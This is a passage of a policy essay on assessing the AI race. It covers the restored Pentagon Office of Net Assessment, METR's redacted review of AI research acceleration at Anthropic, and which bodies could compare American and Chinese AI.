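On 24 October 2025 The Washington Post reported that Hegseth had restored the Office but downgraded it. Its budget was also smaller. But in June 2026 the Pentagon's historians still listed the director's post under "Former and Disestablished Positions" and did not mention a restoration.

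Both accounts are probably right, because the historians list senior positions and the Post was describing an office. The historians warn that their list is not comprehensive, and they seem to count a position as former once it loses its rank. The same chapter of the list includes the Pentagon's privacy and civil liberties position, which Hegseth demoted in October 2025. If the head of the restored Office no longer advises the secretary directly, the head's position would drop off the list of current officials in the same way.

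It therefore seems that a smaller Office exists without the job Marshall held. This conclusion warrants moderate confidence because there is little public evidence about the Office after October 2025. It is unclear who runs it or whether it has completed an assessment.

The direct line to the secretary made the Office dependent on one person. Ashton Carter, who chose Baker in 2015, wanted more work on near-term threats as well as the usual long-term studies. Ten years later Hegseth could close the Office without asking anyone. If Congress created a successor by law and required it to brief a committee, a secretary would find it harder to close, but there would be more leaks and more pressure from politicians.

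### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Marshall needed facts from the armed services, and the defence secretary could order them to supply those facts. In AI, companies hold many of the most important facts and can usually decide what to show. The most detailed public attempt so far to obtain such facts is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

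METR's staff worked on the assessment of Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They held about 15 interviews and reviewed data on training compute, staff numbers and the company's own use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also saw test scores for unreleased models. They did not ask to try those models, and Anthropic could refuse individual requests, as Brinsa explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

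Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This conclusion applied only to well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. METR said it would not have been surprised if the rate were closer to 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

Part of the evidence was an index that combines many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the speed-up, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

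In informal polls, Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate of AI's help, saying on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. The two figures measure different things. A researcher who can set up an experiment in an afternoon may still have to wait for computing power to run it, and the experiment may fail.

METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers speed up. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of research bottlenecks. Readers therefore have to take much of the conclusion on trust. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy on scaling, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

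Publishing a method for faster AI research would speed up the race, which is a serious reason for the redactions. It is a much weaker reason to keep the details from a government assessor who can handle secrets.

Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it splits computing power between improving its models and making them safe. An assessor would especially want to know that split, because it would help show whether the company was using its lead for safety work.

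Inside access still revealed things the public could not have learned. In the public version of an August document, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put the best estimate just below two and called a higher figure plausible. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

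An earlier review by METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk. Among other problems, Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence.

METR depends on companies' goodwill, much as the Office's contractors depended on Marshall's. It acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. One member of its team had also received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. METR disclosed all of this itself, which is reassuring, but it still has an incentive to stay on good terms with the companies.

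On 15 October, two weeks before METR finished this work, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team wider access, similar to that of its own employees. It also said that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. The team has six people, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), and Anthropic can still require some redactions.

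### One company's pace is half an answer

METR did not set out to compare the United States with China, and its finding could fit several different balances. Suppose a Chinese developer is seven months behind an American one, and both have been improving by one unit a month. The gap between them is then seven units. The next year could go in any of these ways:

| What happens to the pace | Gap in capability after a year | Capability lag after a year |
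|---|---|---|
| Neither speeds up | 7 units | 7 months |
| Only the American developer doubles its pace | 19 units | 9.5 months |
| Both double their pace | 7 units | 3.5 months |

In the last row the lag halves only because the Chinese developer covers the same distance faster. It is exactly as far behind in capability as before, though a newspaper might report that China was catching up. An assessor who knew that Anthropic had doubled its pace but knew nothing about DeepSeek's could not tell which of the last two rows applied.

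Better access to American companies could also lead assessors to overestimate the American lead. An assessor who had seen Anthropic's unreleased models might compare them with DeepSeek's released ones. The assessment should compare released models with released models, then estimate separately what each side is holding back.

### Who compares both sides?

Several organisations do parts of the job. CAISI publishes the most careful comparisons of American and Chinese models, while AISI concentrates on dangerous abilities and how well developers can control their systems. RAND has published work on the American and Chinese economies, but it has no right to see companies' internal information.

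In its defence law for 2026, Congress also told the Pentagon to set up an AI futures committee to study where advanced AI is heading, including AGI, what it would mean for American forces, and what rivals are doing. This remit is close to a net assessment, but the deputy secretary and the second most senior military officer lead the committee, and its other members also have large organisations to run. Marshall had little faith in such groups in 1973. People who run the armed services' AI programmes will also find it awkward to report that those programmes are a weakness.

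| Body | Evidence on American AI | Evidence on Chinese AI | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Models that companies let it test | Released models | Organisations, money and military use |
| AISI | Models that companies let it test | Released models | A comparison of the two countries |
| AI futures committee | The armed services' plans | Probably secret intelligence | Distance from the programmes it reviews |
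| RAND | Mostly public data | Mostly public data | A right to see company records |
| METR | Internal records, where companies agree | Released models | The Chinese companies' internal pace |
| The restored Office | Whatever the Pentagon will share | Probably secret intelligence | Its former rank, and perhaps access to companies |

The Pentagon's own AI office would be a poor choice, because its job is to get the armed forces to use AI, so it would be judging its own results. Its work is also becoming harder to track. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that experts want it to publish the kind of information it supplied before it became the Super Intelligence Office.

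So no public body makes a full comparison. CAISI comes closest for models, and JPMorganChase's scorecard covers more of the competition but relies on outside data. Someone may be writing one in secret, perhaps in the restored Office, but the public could not tell whether that person had seen the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

The draft SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies, so assessors would no longer need an invitation. Transformer reported in December 2026 that the bill was still a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, and that most of its measures would take 18 months to start. The evaluators would need protection from the pressures METR faces, for example through a ban on taking jobs at companies they had recently inspected. They would also see only the American side of the competition.

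The best arrangement is probably a team about the size of Marshall's, outside the Pentagon, that combines what those evaluators find with American intelligence on China. Much of the AI competition is commercial, and a company that the Pentagon has labelled a supply chain risk may be reluctant to open its records to a Pentagon office. The director should have a fixed term of perhaps ten years and report to the White House and a committee of Congress. To avoid the Office's troubles with contracts, the team should publish who it pays and how much, and regularly hire people who disagree with its director.
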